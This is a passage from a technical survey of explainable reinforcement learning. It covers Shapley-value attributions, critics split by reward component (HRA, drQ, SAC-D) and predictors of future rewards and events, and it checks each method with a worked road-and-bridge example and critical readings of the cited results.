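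But the first two rows show that the conditional method assigns 0.15 to the wind even if the network ignores the wind reading completely, so it can't show whether the actor uses the wind sensor. The marginal method can, and it is also the better guide to what happens if the sensor breaks, since the "impossible" combinations can then occur. The conditional method describes what information the choice reflects, and its result depends on the states the agent has visited as well as on the network's weights.

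### Learning the attributions with FastSVERL

Exact Shapley values require v(C) for every subset of features, and 36 features have about 69 billion subsets. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore train networks to estimate them. Their method, FastSVERL, explains behaviour in two stages:

1. The first network receives a state in which a special value replaces the missing features, and learns to predict the policy's action probabilities. It can't tell apart states that differ only in those features, so the prediction with the smallest squared error is their average, which is v(C).
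2. The second network outputs one contribution per feature. Training adjusts these so that, for random subsets C, the contributions of the features in C add up to v(C) minus the value with nothing known. A final correction spreads any remaining difference from the total equally over the features.

In the wind and fuel example, the second stage fits 0.3 for wind and 0.1 for fuel, the effect of each reading alone. These add up to 0.4 instead of 0.45, so the correction adds 0.025 to each and gives the exact answers, 0.325 and 0.125. The special value isn't misleading here, because the first network learns what it means.

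For value estimates, the first network predicts V instead. Explaining outcomes requires another network, which uses TD errors to learn the return the agent would get if a given set of features were missing in a given state. This network can learn from new or previously collected experience.

**Old data.** The explanation should reflect the states that the current policy visits, but stored experience comes from earlier policies. Beechey and Şimşek weight each stored step by the current probability of its action divided by its probability when the action was taken. If the road's probability has risen from 0.3 to 0.6, a stored trip by road counts double and a stored trip by bridge counts 0.57 times. In their test, this reduced the error but did not match the accuracy of fresh data. It is unclear why the weighting helped, because the weights in any one state average to 1 (here, 0.3 × 2 + 0.7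 × 0.57), so on average they don't change how much that state counts. A full correction would also have to weight the earlier choices that brought the agent to that state.

The explanation networks can train alongside the agent as its policy changes. With one or two explanation updates per policy update, their error rose sharply when the policy improved quickly, but it stayed relatively low with 10 or 50 updates.

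Beechey and Şimşek measured accuracy on a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with 8 features and 53 states, where exact Shapley values are available. The mean squared error fell below 0.01 for the outcome attributions and for both estimates those attributions rely on. For a probability, a mean squared error of 0.01 would mean a typical error of 0.1, nearly as large as fuel's contribution of 0.125, so users would need to know how far below 0.01 it fell.

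In versions of the game with 24 to 36 features, the largest with at least 280 billion states, the first network needed 1.1 to 1.3 million updates and the second 0.7 to 0.8 million, with no clear increase as the game grew. Nobody can check those attributions against exact values, and the second network's low training loss shows only that it fits the first network's estimates. Beechey and Şimşek didn't record computing time. They also tried replacing the first network with a single randomly drawn matching state at each update, which halved the total updates in the small game and avoided the first network's errors. The agent in the small game was a deep Q-network, so the accuracy figures for that game don't come from a separate actor.

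### RSA2C: attributions that steer training

Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, use Shapley values during training. Their agent, RSA2C, has an actor, a critic for V and a critic for the advantage. Instead of neural networks, it uses kernel methods, which compute an output for the current state from its similarity to a set of stored states. The actor measures similarity as

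κ(s, s′) = exp( −½ Σᵢ wᵢ (sᵢ − s′ᵢ)² )

where the weight wᵢ comes from feature i's contribution to V. If wind has a weight of 0.325 and fuel 0.125, two states that differ by 2 units of wind have a similarity of 0.52, while two that differ by 2 units of fuel have a similarity of 0.78. The actor therefore generalises less between states with different winds. The advantage critic uses the same weights, but the value critic doesn't, because errors in its estimates would then feed back into its own attributions.

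RSA2C has a marginal and a conditional version. Judging by the equations, the abstract swaps their labels. The table gives average returns (higher is better) over ten random seeds on three simulated control tasks.

| Agent | Pendulum | BipedalWalker | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA2C, marginal | −139.83 | 279.18 | About 950–980 |
| RSA2C, conditional | −141.86 | 275.72 | About 950–980 |
| Same design, equal attributions | −693.08 | 264.92 | About 950–980 |
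| Same design, no attributions | −719.00 | 263.91 | About 950–980 |
| SAC | −160.50 | 313.50 | About 3,764 |

The attributions made a large difference on Pendulum, a small one on BipedalWalker and almost none on Ant, which has 105 state features. Li and colleagues think the limits of the kernel method explain the limited results on Ant. When they added noise to the readings on BipedalWalker, RSA2C was steadier than SAC. At the highest noise level, SAC's return fell to about 252, while both versions of RSA2C stayed near 270.

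Better returns don't show that the attributions are faithful. On Pendulum, two inputs range from −1 to 1, while the third, angular velocity, ranges from −8 to 8. With equal weights, differences in velocity dominate the similarity measure. Any weights that reduced the influence of velocity might therefore help, whether or not they reflected what the critic had learned. By the end of training, the marginal version did rank velocity lowest. Comparing RSA2C with an agent whose fixed weights only even out the ranges would show how much of the gain comes from rescaling.

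The two versions also reached almost the same return with different attributions. Early in training on Pendulum, the marginal version ranked the sine of the angle last, while the conditional version emphasised it. On BipedalWalker, the marginal version gave most features contributions near zero, while the conditional version spread credit over many joints and velocities. Each set of attributions could be faithful to its own definition of a missing feature, but we can't judge from the returns whether either is. Li and colleagues support their claim that the attributions are interpretable by showing that they fit the physics of the tasks, and they found a physical explanation for both rankings on Pendulum.

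Even perfect attributions of V would describe the critic, and the actor may need different information. In the earlier assembly-line example, the best actor needs only the condition of the current part, which has no effect on an exact critic's output. Weights derived from that critic would make good and defective parts look almost identical to the actor. RSA2C is designed so that features with high weights count for more when the actor compares states, but the action may still barely depend on them. An analyst could test this by changing the trained agent's inputs one reading at a time, measuring how much the action changes, and checking whether the features with the largest attributions also have the largest effects.

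## Splitting the critic by reward component

Shapley values can show that the wind reading made the vehicle more likely to take the road, but not whether the road is better because it avoids a fall or because it saves fuel. A split critic, which has a separate output for each part of the reward, can help answer that. The reward at the junction has three parts: +10 for a delivery, −10 for a fall and −1 for fuel on every step. Ordinary training code adds these terms into a single number before the critic learns from them, but a split critic learns from each term separately.

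### Why the parts add up

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of components, R = Σᵢ wᵢRᵢ. For a fixed policy, let Qᵢ(s,a) be the expected discounted sum of component i alone, after the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. Then

Q(s,a) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ Σᵢ wᵢRᵢ,ₜ ] = Σᵢ wᵢ E[ Σₜ γᵗ Rᵢ,ₜ ] = Σᵢ wᵢQᵢ(s,a)

The middle step swaps the order of the two sums and uses linearity of expectation, which holds even if the terms are correlated. Each component can be an arbitrarily complicated function of the state, because the total reward only has to be linear in the components. V and the advantage decompose the same way.

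| Component | Q(road) | Q(bridge) | Road minus bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 8.1 | 8 | +0.1 |
| Falling | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Fuel | −2.71 | −1 | −1.71 |
| Total | 5.39 | 5 | +0.39 |

The component Q-values don't include the weights, so an analyst can change the weights without retraining the critic. For example, doubling the weight on fuel gives 2.68 for the road and 4 for the bridge, the same values as subtracting 1 from every step's reward gave earlier. The routes tie when the weight on fuel is about 23% above its original value.

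### Whose future the components describe

The proof works only if every component's expectation is over the same future behaviour. The Hybrid Reward Architecture, or HRA, gives this up. It comes from van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, who wanted agents to learn faster. Their network has one output, or head, per component, and the agent takes the action with the highest sum. But the training target for head k is

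Rₖ + γ maxₐ′ Qₖ(s′,a′)

so each head is trained as if the agent will care about nothing but that component from the next step on.

At the junction, the best delivery value is 8.1 (by road), the best falling value is 0 (by road) and the best fuel value is −1 (by bridge). These add up to 7.1, but neither route is worth more than 5.39, because the sum combines the road's delivery and falling values with the bridge's fuel value. In a variant of this example, one step before the junction, the vehicle can either drive on, for a fuel reward of −1, or hand the parcel to a courier for a reward of 4.5. Driving on is worth −1 + 0.9 × 5.39, or 3.85. HRA overestimates this by 1.54, so the vehicle drives on even though the courier's reward is higher. The fuel head predicts −1.9, but the vehicle then takes the road and its discounted fuel reward is −3.44.

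Van Seijen and colleagues knew that acting on the summed values would generally not give the best policy, but accepted this because the separate values were easier to learn. HRA beat a deep Q-network with an identical network on a fruit-collecting task and scored above human level on Ms. Pac-Man. On the fruit task, it did best with another target, which evaluates every component under the same random policy. Those components add up exactly, but they describe what would happen if the agent moved at random after its next action. For an explanation, the components must all be evaluated under the policy the agent actually follows.

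Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, fixed this for Q-learning. Their method, drQ, first finds the next action with the highest total and then uses that one action in every component's target:

a⁺ = argmaxₐ′ Σ_c Q_c(s′,a′)

Q_c(s,a) moves towards r_c + γQ_c(s′,a⁺)

They proved that each component converges to its true value under the optimal policy if the values are stored in a table and the usual conditions for Q-learning hold. They also tried a version of SARSA, whose target uses the action the agent takes next, including exploratory moves. Its components are correct for an agent that sometimes acts at random, but they don't describe the trained agent people see, which usually runs without exploration.

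Juozapaitis and colleagues measured the errors on a grid with cliffs, a monster, gold and treasure, which was small enough to compute the true component values. The neural-network versions of drQ and SARSA ended up with almost no error, while HRA's error stayed large. In the square directly below the treasure, the HRA agent kept walking into a wall until the episode ended. Its component values showed that this was because moving up would collect the treasure and end the episode, while for every other move, the gold head predicted that the agent could still fetch the gold and the treasure head predicted that it could still fetch the treasure.

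HRA's values can explain an HRA agent's choice, because the agent chooses by their sum, but they don't correctly predict what the agent will collect. For example, it would be false to say "It bumped into the wall because it was going to get the gold", since the agent never went for the gold.

### Reward differences and the shortest sufficient reason

Juozapaitis and colleagues define the reward difference explanation (RDX) as the list of differences Q_c(s,a₁) − Q_c(s,a₂), one for each reward component c. The last column of the table above is the RDX for the road and the bridge. Positive entries are reasons for the first action, and negative entries are reasons against it. Juozapaitis and colleagues draw the RDX as a bar chart. Anderson and colleagues included reward bars in a study with 124 participants.

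A reward with a dozen components gives a dozen bars, so the paper also defines a minimal sufficient explanation, or MSX. An analyst can find it in four steps:

1. Add up the sizes of all the negative differences. At the junction, the only one is fuel, so this disadvantage is 1.71.
2. Collect positive differences, largest first, until their sum exceeds the disadvantage. Falling is enough by itself, because 2 is greater than 1.71. This set is called MSX⁺.
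3. Add up MSX⁺ again without its smallest member. With falling left out, nothing remains, so the sum is 0.
4. Collect negative differences, largest first, until their total size exceeds the sum from step 3. Fuel is enough. This set, MSX⁻, shows why every member of MSX⁺ was needed.

The explanation is then that avoiding a fall outweighs the extra fuel. It omits delivery because the 0.1 doesn't change which action ranks higher. If the first action is at least as good on every component, Juozapaitis and colleagues intend both sets to be empty. Their formula would still keep one positive reason, because it requires a sum greater than zero and the sum of an empty set is zero.

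The delivery bar is small because two large effects nearly cancel. Taking the road makes delivery certain instead of 80% likely, which adds 2 to the value, but delays it by two steps, which subtracts 1.9. Splitting by reward type can't separate these effects. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) also splits each component by time step.

The explanation also depends on how the programmer divided the reward. If falls and fuel had been grouped under "penalties", the road would be better by 0.29 on penalties and by 0.1 on delivery, and the bars would show no trade-off. Both sets of bars would be correct, and the agent, the routes and the total would be the same.

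In Lunar Lander, a game in which the agent has to land a spacecraft on a pad, the reward includes a bonus for landing, a penalty for crashing, fuel costs, and shaping terms for such things as speed and distance from the pad. Juozapaitis and colleagues unexpectedly found from the bars that the shaping terms governed nearly all the agent's decisions. Even close to the ground, where the crash penalty might seem most important, the MSX for firing the main engine contained only the shaping terms for speed and distance.

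Exact potential-based shaping couldn't have this effect. As shown earlier, it changes every Q-value in a state by the same amount, so its bar would be zero for any pair of actions. If the shaping bars are large, either the shaping wasn't exactly potential-based or the critic's component values were wrong.

Component values can be wrong. HRA's heads estimated large positive values for some of Lunar Lander's penalties, which can never be positive. The researchers traced this error to the optimiser, which produced small positive values early in training. The updates then fed these values back into the targets and amplified them. If the critic had estimated only a single total, the other components could have hidden the error.

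### SAC-D, one update at a time

MacGlashan and colleagues brought the split to actor-critic agents. Their general recipe is to give the critic one output per component, train each output on its own reward, and add the outputs together again before updating the actor. SAC-D applies this to soft actor-critic. One update goes as follows:

1. The algorithm draws a transition from the replay buffer, with a list of m rewards instead of one.
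2. It samples a next action a′ from the actor and adds the entropy bonus to the list as an extra component, −γα log π(a′|s′).
3. It adds up the outputs of each of the two target critics at s′ and a′, and picks the critic with the lower total.
4. It takes every component's target from that critic: yᵢ = rᵢ + γQᵢ(s′,a′).
5. It moves the outputs of both current critics towards these targets.
6. It updates the actor to increase the total Q-value, again the lower of the two critics' totals, plus the entropy bonus for the current action.

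Because a′ comes from the actor and is the same for every component, the outputs all estimate the returns of the current policy.

The paper omits the minus sign from the entropy component in step 2, both in the text and in the algorithm. Without it, the component targets don't add up to the SAC target given earlier in the paper, r + γ(Q(s′,a′) − α log π(a′|s′)). For a step that leads to our junction, with a temperature of 0.96 and a road probability of 0.6, the entropy bonus averages +0.58. Without the minus sign it would be −0.58, so the critic would penalise randomness while the actor's update rewarded it. SAC-D performed about as well as SAC, so this is probably a misprint and not a mistake in the code.

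Step 3 matters more than it might seem. A simpler version, SAC-D-Naive, takes the lower of the two critics' estimates separately for each component. Suppose the critics estimate the bridge like this:

| | Delivery | Falling | Fuel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First critic | 9 | −3 | −1 | 5 |
| Second critic | 8 | −1.5 | −1.2 | 5.3 |
| Lower estimate of each component | 8 | −3 | −1.2 | 3.8 |

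The last row takes the lower value of each component from the two critics, and its total is well below either critic's. SAC-D would use the first row, because it has two critics to stop the actor from exploiting overestimates, and the actor uses only the totals.

The components share most of the critic's weights, so an update that improves one output can make another worse, and a component with very large errors can dominate the update. The SAC-D-CAGrad variant therefore uses conflict-averse gradient descent in step 5. This method replaces the average of the components' gradients with a nearby direction chosen to make the smallest improvement among the components as large as possible.

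### Results on eight tasks

MacGlashan and colleagues compared these versions with SAC on eight simulated control tasks, using SAC's published settings and ten runs of each. SAC-D-Naive did significantly worse than SAC overall. SAC-D-CAGrad did slightly better than SAC, though its scores varied more. SAC-D with plain averaging was similar to SAC or a little worse on most tasks, but much worse on Ant, a four-legged robot.

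The Ant result shows why a split critic can be harder to train. Even an untrained Ant rarely ends an episode by failing, so the replay buffer held few such endings, and the critic predicted them badly. At an ending, every component's future return drops to zero at once. In an ordinary critic, errors in the positive and negative components may partly cancel, but a split critic has to learn from each error in full. Removing these endings from the task considerably narrowed the gap between SAC-D and SAC.

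Conflict-averse gradients slow training. On one task, SAC made 174 training steps per second, SAC-D made 142 and SAC-D-CAGrad made 26. A designer with only enough compute for plain averaging would have to watch for rare endings.

### What influence measures

An RDX compares two actions, but a continuous action has endless alternatives. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore ask how far the action would move if one component disappeared. Ideally, one would find the best policy with the component and the best policy without it, and compare their actions, but this means solving the task again for every component. Their influence metric uses a single gradient step from the actor's usual action ā instead. If Q₋ᵢ is the total without component i, λ is the step size and ∇ is the slope with respect to the action, then

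Iᵢ(s) = λ ‖∇Q(s,ā) − ∇Q₋ᵢ(s,ā)‖

Linearity makes this much simpler. The difference between Q and Q₋ᵢ is just wᵢQᵢ, so

Iᵢ(s) = λ |wᵢ| ‖∇Qᵢ(s,ā)‖

A component's influence is the steepness of its own weighted Q-value at the actor's action, and the other components don't appear in the formula. This doesn't fit the paper's illustration of the metric, which describes one component as having low influence because another outweighs it. Under the formula, a second component can only reduce the first one's fractional influence, which is its share of the sum of all the influences.

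Suppose the action is the vehicle's speed. For each extra km/h, the delivery value rises by 0.5, the falling value drops by 0.5 and the fuel value drops by 0.02. Delivery and falling each have 49% of the influence and fuel has 2%. But delivery and falling cancel exactly, leaving a total slope of −0.02, so the actor should slow down because of fuel alone. The metric is right to give delivery and falling large shares, since removing either would change the speed a lot, but it doesn't measure which component determines whether the actor should speed up or slow down.

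The slopes should also cancel in a trained agent, because the total slope is zero at a peak of Q. If there are only two components, their weighted slopes are then equal and opposite, so each has exactly 50% of the influence whatever the task (unless both slopes are zero, when the shares are undefined). A plot of fractional influence over training could therefore drift towards 50% for each component simply because the actor was getting better at maximizing Q.

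The gradient step can also miss an important component. If the risk of falling starts only at 50 km/h, the falling value is flat at 30 km/h and its influence there is zero, even though the best speed without that risk might be 70 km/h. For these reasons, it is better to look at the signed slopes and test a few speeds far from the current one.

Influence is still useful for finding moments to examine. MacGlashan and colleagues plotted it for one run of Bipedal Walker Hardcore, in which a two-legged robot must cross rough ground. The reward for moving forward had the most influence except at two points, where the penalty for falling had more. At the first, the robot was close to falling into a pit. After the second, it was stuck at an obstacle, and the researchers inferred that it preferred standing still to falling.

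### Two faults found with component values

In Lunar Lander, MacGlashan and colleagues compared each component's predicted value with the return the agent then collected. The predictions matched well until the end of the episode, when they all became flat. This was correct for most components, but the return from the landing bonus kept rising. The simulator waits many steps after touchdown before it gives the bonus. The lander's readings don't change during the wait, so the critic had no information about how much longer it would last.

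The researchers added a reading for the time since the lander had stopped moving. They then trained two new value models, one with this reading and one without, on 2,000 recorded trips, and tested both on the last 25 steps of 200 further successful landings.

| Readings | Typical error | Correlation with the actual return |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.61 | 0.521 |
| With time since stopping | 1.05 | 0.996 |

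The size of the original error is consistent with the diagnosis. If a bonus of 100 arrives on the last of those 25 steps, its discounted value rises from about 79 to 100 over them, and the best constant guess would have a typical error of about 6.4. The test used trips from an existing policy, so it shows that the critic lacked information but doesn't show that the missing reading made the agent land badly.

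The crash values also sometimes rose above zero, which is impossible for a penalty. The researchers capped the training targets at zero and penalised positive predictions. This didn't change how well the agent learned, but it made the values easier to interpret.

The fault in Bipedal Walker Hardcore did affect behaviour. Early in training, agents tended to stand still. The falling penalty had most of the influence, and the predicted value of moving forward was close to zero. A robot that moves at random falls far more often than it walks, so it often receives the penalty and rarely receives the reward for progress. MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that the penalty was limiting exploration.

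Influence alone is weak evidence for this. If the critic has learned nothing about moving forward, its forward value is flat, and the falling penalty gets a large share of the influence by default. But the researchers also tested their conclusion. They started the penalty's weight near zero and raised it to its normal value during training. Over the first 200,000 training steps, these agents made significantly more forward progress than agents with a constant penalty, in ten runs of each. The split made the test convenient, because the critic's targets stay the same when a weight changes. (MacGlashan and colleagues' team report that the weight came close to 1 after a million steps, whereas their printed formula reaches 0.99 in under 7,000, so a repeat of the experiment would need the original code.)

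SAC-D eventually learned good policies on both tasks without any of these changes. The researchers chose familiar tasks to demonstrate a way of finding faults. The savings would matter more on a new task where each training run is expensive.

### What the split requires

A critic can learn components only if someone can write the reward as a sum of them. A chess program's reward of 1 for a win and 0 otherwise has only one term, so there is nothing to split. In other cases the reward has several terms, but the code doesn't return them separately. *TalkToAgent* (2025) has a language model rewrite the reward function so that it does. An engineer can run the old and new functions on the same transitions to check that the terms add up to the original reward. This check doesn't show whether the terms are sensibly named or divided.

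A critic can also estimate a quantity outside the reward. *xSRL* (2024) uses separate critics to estimate a policy's task reward and its future safety cost. A safety critic may correctly predict that the bridge is risky. But if the safety cost had no part in the actor's training, its weight is zero, and the risk can't be why the vehicle avoids the bridge.

All the component values are estimates for the current policy, so changing the weights doesn't show what a retrained agent would do. Doubling the weight on fuel gives the junction a value of 3.21, because the current policy still takes the road six times in ten. A retrained agent would take the bridge and get 4. The difference can be much larger in a task with many later choices.

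Another problem arises when the components' weights change during training, as in *Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning* (2025), which trains a value network with one branch per component. The final weights are the right ones for adding up the components, but the actor may still behave in ways it learned under earlier weights.

### Split critics in robots

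Roboticists now use split critics mainly to make training easier. *SLAC* (Hu, Stone and Martín-Martín, 2025) trained a two-armed mobile robot with a version of SAC that has one Q-function per reward term. The robot learned tasks such as wiping a whiteboard in about 50 minutes of practice. It succeeded in 7 to 9 of 10 trials on each of four tasks, compared with at most 4 for the other methods. It also used a set of actions learned in simulation, so these results don't isolate the effect of the split.

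Hu and colleagues also test, before training, which parts of the action affect which reward terms, and they give each Q-function only the relevant parts. This could help with explanation. If the test finds that the base's movement doesn't affect the reward for keeping a bag in place, that reward has no influence on the base, by construction. But the test uses the reward from a single high-level action, so it could miss a movement that affects the reward only later, by changing the robot's position.

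Many of the other robots are trained with PPO, where splitting the critic supports weaker explanations. *Contact-Guided Exploration for Non-Prehensile Locomanipulation with Multi-Critic RL* (2026) fits three value heads to observed returns and trains the actor on a weighted sum of three advantages. At the junction, such heads would output 8.06 for delivery, −0.8 for falling and −2.03 for fuel. These values are averages over both routes, so a reader can't tell from them which route carries the risk of a fall. PPO also has the weaker link between critic and actor that MacGlashan and colleagues warn about.

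It is hard to judge whether the split makes such robots better. In *Critic Architecture Matters* (2026), a humanoid with separate critics for walking and reaching had a 65.2% rate of valid reaches, compared with 53.8% for one with a single critic. But the comparison used only one run of each, and the runs differed in their update rule, curriculum and reward weights. According to the paper, the gain can't be attributed to the critic.

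Some designs also change the actor's objective. *Multi-critic Learning for Whole-body End-effector Twist Tracking* (2025) groups the rewards of a legged robot with an arm into locomotion, manipulation and foot contact, and normalises each group's advantages before adding them. Normalising usually means subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, which gives less weight to groups whose advantages vary a lot.

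This could reverse the choice at the junction. Suppose delivery and falling form one group, fuel forms another, and the actor learns from whole returns. The standard deviation of the advantages is about 5.16 for the first group, because bridge crossings have such different outcomes, and 0.84 for fuel. The road's average advantage is +0.84 in the first group and −0.68 for fuel, a total of +0.16. Dividing by the standard deviations changes the two averages to +0.16 and −0.82, so training pushes the vehicle towards the bridge. An analyst who added up the exact component values with the original weights would still find that the road was better by 0.39, and would wrongly conclude that the actor had failed to learn its task.

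## Reading out the future the agent expects

A Q-value adds up rewards that may arrive at different times. At the junction, the road's value of 5.39 consists of −1 on the first step, −0.9 on the second and 7.29 on the third, while the bridge's value of 5 comes all at once. Splitting the critic by reward component separates fuel from delivery, but each component's value is still a sum over time.

Several methods recover the timing, or the events behind it, by training a network to predict more than one number. Whether these predictions explain a choice depends on whether the agent uses them to choose. If the vehicle avoids the bridge because its own network predicts a fall, that prediction explains the choice even if the bridge is safe. If the prediction comes from a separate network whose output the vehicle never uses, and the prediction is wrong, the explanation is wrong too.

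### One output for each future step

*Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) replaces each Q-value with a list of expected rewards. Its method, temporal reward decomposition, gives the network N + 1 outputs per action. The first N are the discounted rewards expected on each of the next N steps, and the last is the total discounted reward expected after that. The outputs add up to the Q-value for the same reason that reward components do.

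The backup shifts the list by one place. With N = 3, the lists for the road, leaving out the final output (which is 0), are:

- Last stretch: 9, 0, 0
- Middle stretch: −1, 8.1, 0
- Choosing the road at the junction: −1, −0.9, 7.29

Each list is the next state's list multiplied by 0.9 and shifted one place right, with the new reward in front. Any value pushed off the end goes into the final output. As in drQ, the next action is the one with the highest total.

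Towers and colleagues found that training only the sum did not produce the right list. A wrong list can have the right sum. For example, −1, 6.39 and 0 also add up to 5.39 but put the delivery a step too early. They therefore compare each element of the prediction with its target. A designer can make the prediction reach further ahead without adding outputs by letting each output cover several steps. For example, six outputs that cover five steps each reach 30 steps ahead.

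They tested the method by retraining existing deep Q-network agents on three Atari games, first on each old agent's recorded experience and then on new play. In one run with N = 25, the new agents scored 399 in Breakout, 1,444 in Space Invaders and 2,756 in Ms. Pac-Man, compared with 387, 1,324 and 2,433 for the originals. Training was about 10% slower. The new agents choose actions by the sum of their outputs, so the predictions are part of the decision. But the predictions explain the retrained agent, which may differ from the original even if it scores about the same.

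There is less evidence about how accurate the outputs are. Towers and colleagues show that the summed outputs came close to the original agents' Q-values, but this doesn't test whether the rewards are predicted for the right steps. A better check would compare each output with the reward the agent receives on that step in new episodes.

The lists can still be informative. In one Seaquest frame, the difference between the lists for waiting and firing spiked in one direction, soon afterwards spiked in the other, and then stayed near zero, because waiting only delayed the reward. In Breakout, a saliency map for the reward one step ahead centred on the ball, while the map for 40 steps ahead put more emphasis on the bricks.

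In Space Invaders, where training clipped every reward to 0 or 1, the expected reward on a step is also the probability of getting a reward on that step. The agent's predictions had sharp peaks 6 and 15 steps ahead, while predictions of later rewards were spread over several steps because their timing was less certain. Expected rewards can't be read as probabilities when rewards come in different sizes. The bridge's list contains only a 5 on the first step, which looks like a certain reward of 5, although every crossing gives either 9 or −11.

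### Predicting events instead of rewards

A general value function has the same form as a value function but adds up a signal other than the reward. The signal might be fuel used, or 1 whenever the vehicle falls and 0 otherwise. The Bellman backup still works because its derivation doesn't require the signal to be a reward.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* uses such signals to predict the probability of an event on each future step. The method, TPD, learns a separate total for each horizon h, where Qₕ covers only the next h steps and o is the signal on the current step:

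Qₕ(s,a) moves towards o + γQₕ₋₁(s′,a′), with Q₀ = 0

The next action a′ comes from the policy under study. If the signal is the reward, the road's totals are −1, −1.9 and 5.39. Subtracting each total from the next gives −1, −0.9 and 7.29, and removing the discount gives −1, −1 and 9. If the signals are events, the result is a timetable:

| Route | Delivery | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Road | 1 on the third step | 0 throughout |
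| Bridge | 0.8 on the first step | 0.2 on the first step |

These probabilities separate the bridge's two outcomes, and 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × (−11) equals the original value of 5. A single discounted total for deliveries would misleadingly make the two routes look almost equally reliable, since it is 0.81 for the road and 0.8 for the bridge.

Removing the discount also magnifies errors. At γ = 0.9, the weight on a reward 20 steps away is about 0.12, so dividing by that weight makes an error about eight times as large. Setting γ to 1 for the predictor avoids this and is possible because the horizon is finite.

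The backup needs only single transitions, so the data can come from a more exploratory policy than the one being explained. This allows predictions for actions the agent never chooses. According to the paper, only the totals can be learned this way, not the outcome for each step. However, the shifted backup of Towers and colleagues learns the separate steps from single transitions.

The researchers tested TPD on a small taxi game with limited fuel, in which traffic blocks one move in ten. They trained a Q-learning agent and predictors for six events, then compared the predictions with exact probabilities. The table gives results for three of these events, averaged over ten runs. Typical errors are the square root of the mean squared error.

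| Event | Typical error, chosen actions | Typical error, other actions | Largest error, chosen actions | Largest error, other actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping off the passenger | 0.014 | 0.010 | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| Running out of fuel | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| Moving | 0.022 | 0.024 | 0.28 | 0.78 |

The typical errors are small, but a predictor that always output zero might also do well on average for a rare event such as running out of fuel. The worst errors matter more to someone asking about a particular decision. For these three events, they are largest for the actions the agent did not choose, which are the actions people ask about in contrastive questions.

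When the taxi had 10 units of fuel, the predictions showed it collecting its passenger after 4 or 5 steps and finishing after about 10. With 9 units, they showed it refuelling first and collecting the passenger only after about 18 steps. In another state, the best move led to a quick pickup but had a probability of about 0.5 of running out of fuel on the sixth step. The alternative had a comparable risk and took longer. The Q-values of the two moves would have shown which was better but not that both were dangerous.

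**Successor features.** These are general value functions for a list of features φ, chosen so that the reward is a weighted sum of them. If the weights are w and the expected discounted totals of the features are ψ(s,a), then

Q(s,a) = w · ψ(s,a)

For the junction, the features could be deliveries, falls and steps driven, with weights of 10, −10 and −1. The road's totals are 0.81, 0 and 2.71, and the bridge's are 0.8, 0.2 and 1. Multiplying each total by its weight and adding the results gives 5.39 for the road and 5 for the bridge. The arithmetic is the same as for reward components, but the totals are in units of events and steps instead of reward.

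### Computing Q from the predictions

An analyst can compute these totals for any agent, but an agent that never used them didn't choose the road because of them. Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, solved this by making the agent depend on its predictions. Their network first predicts the future totals of features chosen by a person, such as fuel use or a safe landing. A second network, the combining function C, sees only those totals and turns them into a Q-value:

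Q(s,a) = C( Q_F(s,a) )

where Q_F is the list of predicted totals. The agent takes the action with the highest Q, and the totals describe what happens if it continues to do so. The design is therefore circular, because the policy depends on the predictions and the predictions are about the policy. Each training step makes two updates:

1. It moves the feature predictions towards the features just observed plus the discounted predictions for the next state and the agent's preferred action there.
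2. It moves the output of C towards the usual Q-learning target, leaving the prediction network unchanged.

Because the updates are separate, errors in predicting reward can't turn the "fuel" output into something other than a fuel prediction. Lin and colleagues proved that, in a version that uses tables, the policy converges to the best one if the features carry enough information and the training targets stay fixed for long enough between updates.

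Lin and colleagues use integrated gradients, as in the CoinRun study described earlier, to explain why the agent prefers one action to another, but they start from the rejected action's predictions instead of from zero. The contributions then add up to the difference in Q between the two actions. If C is a weighted sum, the junction's contributions are the same as the bars from reward decomposition. Lin and colleagues also use the minimal sufficient explanation to shorten long lists of contributions.

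In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and in Lunar Lander, the researchers' agents performed statistically indistinguishably from ordinary deep Q-networks over ten runs. In Tug of War, a strategy game built in StarCraft II, an agent with 17 features won nearly all its games. An agent with the same narrow layer of 17 values but no training to predict features consistently failed to learn. By the end of training, the errors in the predictions were small when compared with simulated futures.

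The explanations exposed mistakes that a high average score would have hidden. When the cart was near the right edge of the track, the agent pushed left, and the explanation correctly centred on the cart's position. In the mirror-image state, the agent again pushed left, towards the nearby edge. This time the explanation centred on the pole's angle, so the agent had apparently not learned how dangerous the left edge was.

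In a game of Tug of War against an unfamiliar opponent, the agent had enough money to stop a large attack in the bottom lane but added only one building there and lost. It predicted that more buildings would protect the bottom base, but chose not to add them because its combining function gave more weight to damage it wrongly expected to inflict later in the top lane. Lin and colleagues think this happened because the agent's training opponent had never beaten it with such an attack.

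These agents have no separate actor. If a designer put the same structure into the critic of a PPO or SAC agent, the predictions would fully explain the critic's output, but the actor could still choose actions inconsistent with that output.

### Belief maps and what Q alone can't reveal

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, wanted to show which future states lie behind a Q-value without changing how the agent learns. Next to each Q-value they store a belief map, H(s,a), which contains the expected discounted number of visits to every state-action pair. (Visit counts of this kind are also known as the successor representation.) Whenever the agent updates a Q-value, the algorithm updates the map with the same transition, the same step size α and the same next action a*:

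H(s,a) ← H(s,a) + α[ 1(s,a) + γH(s′,a*) − H(s,a) ]

Here 1(s,a) adds one visit to the current pair. The full map for the road has 1 visit to the junction, 0.9 to the middle stretch and 0.81 to the last. Multiplying these by their rewards of −1, −1 and 9 and adding the results gives 5.39.

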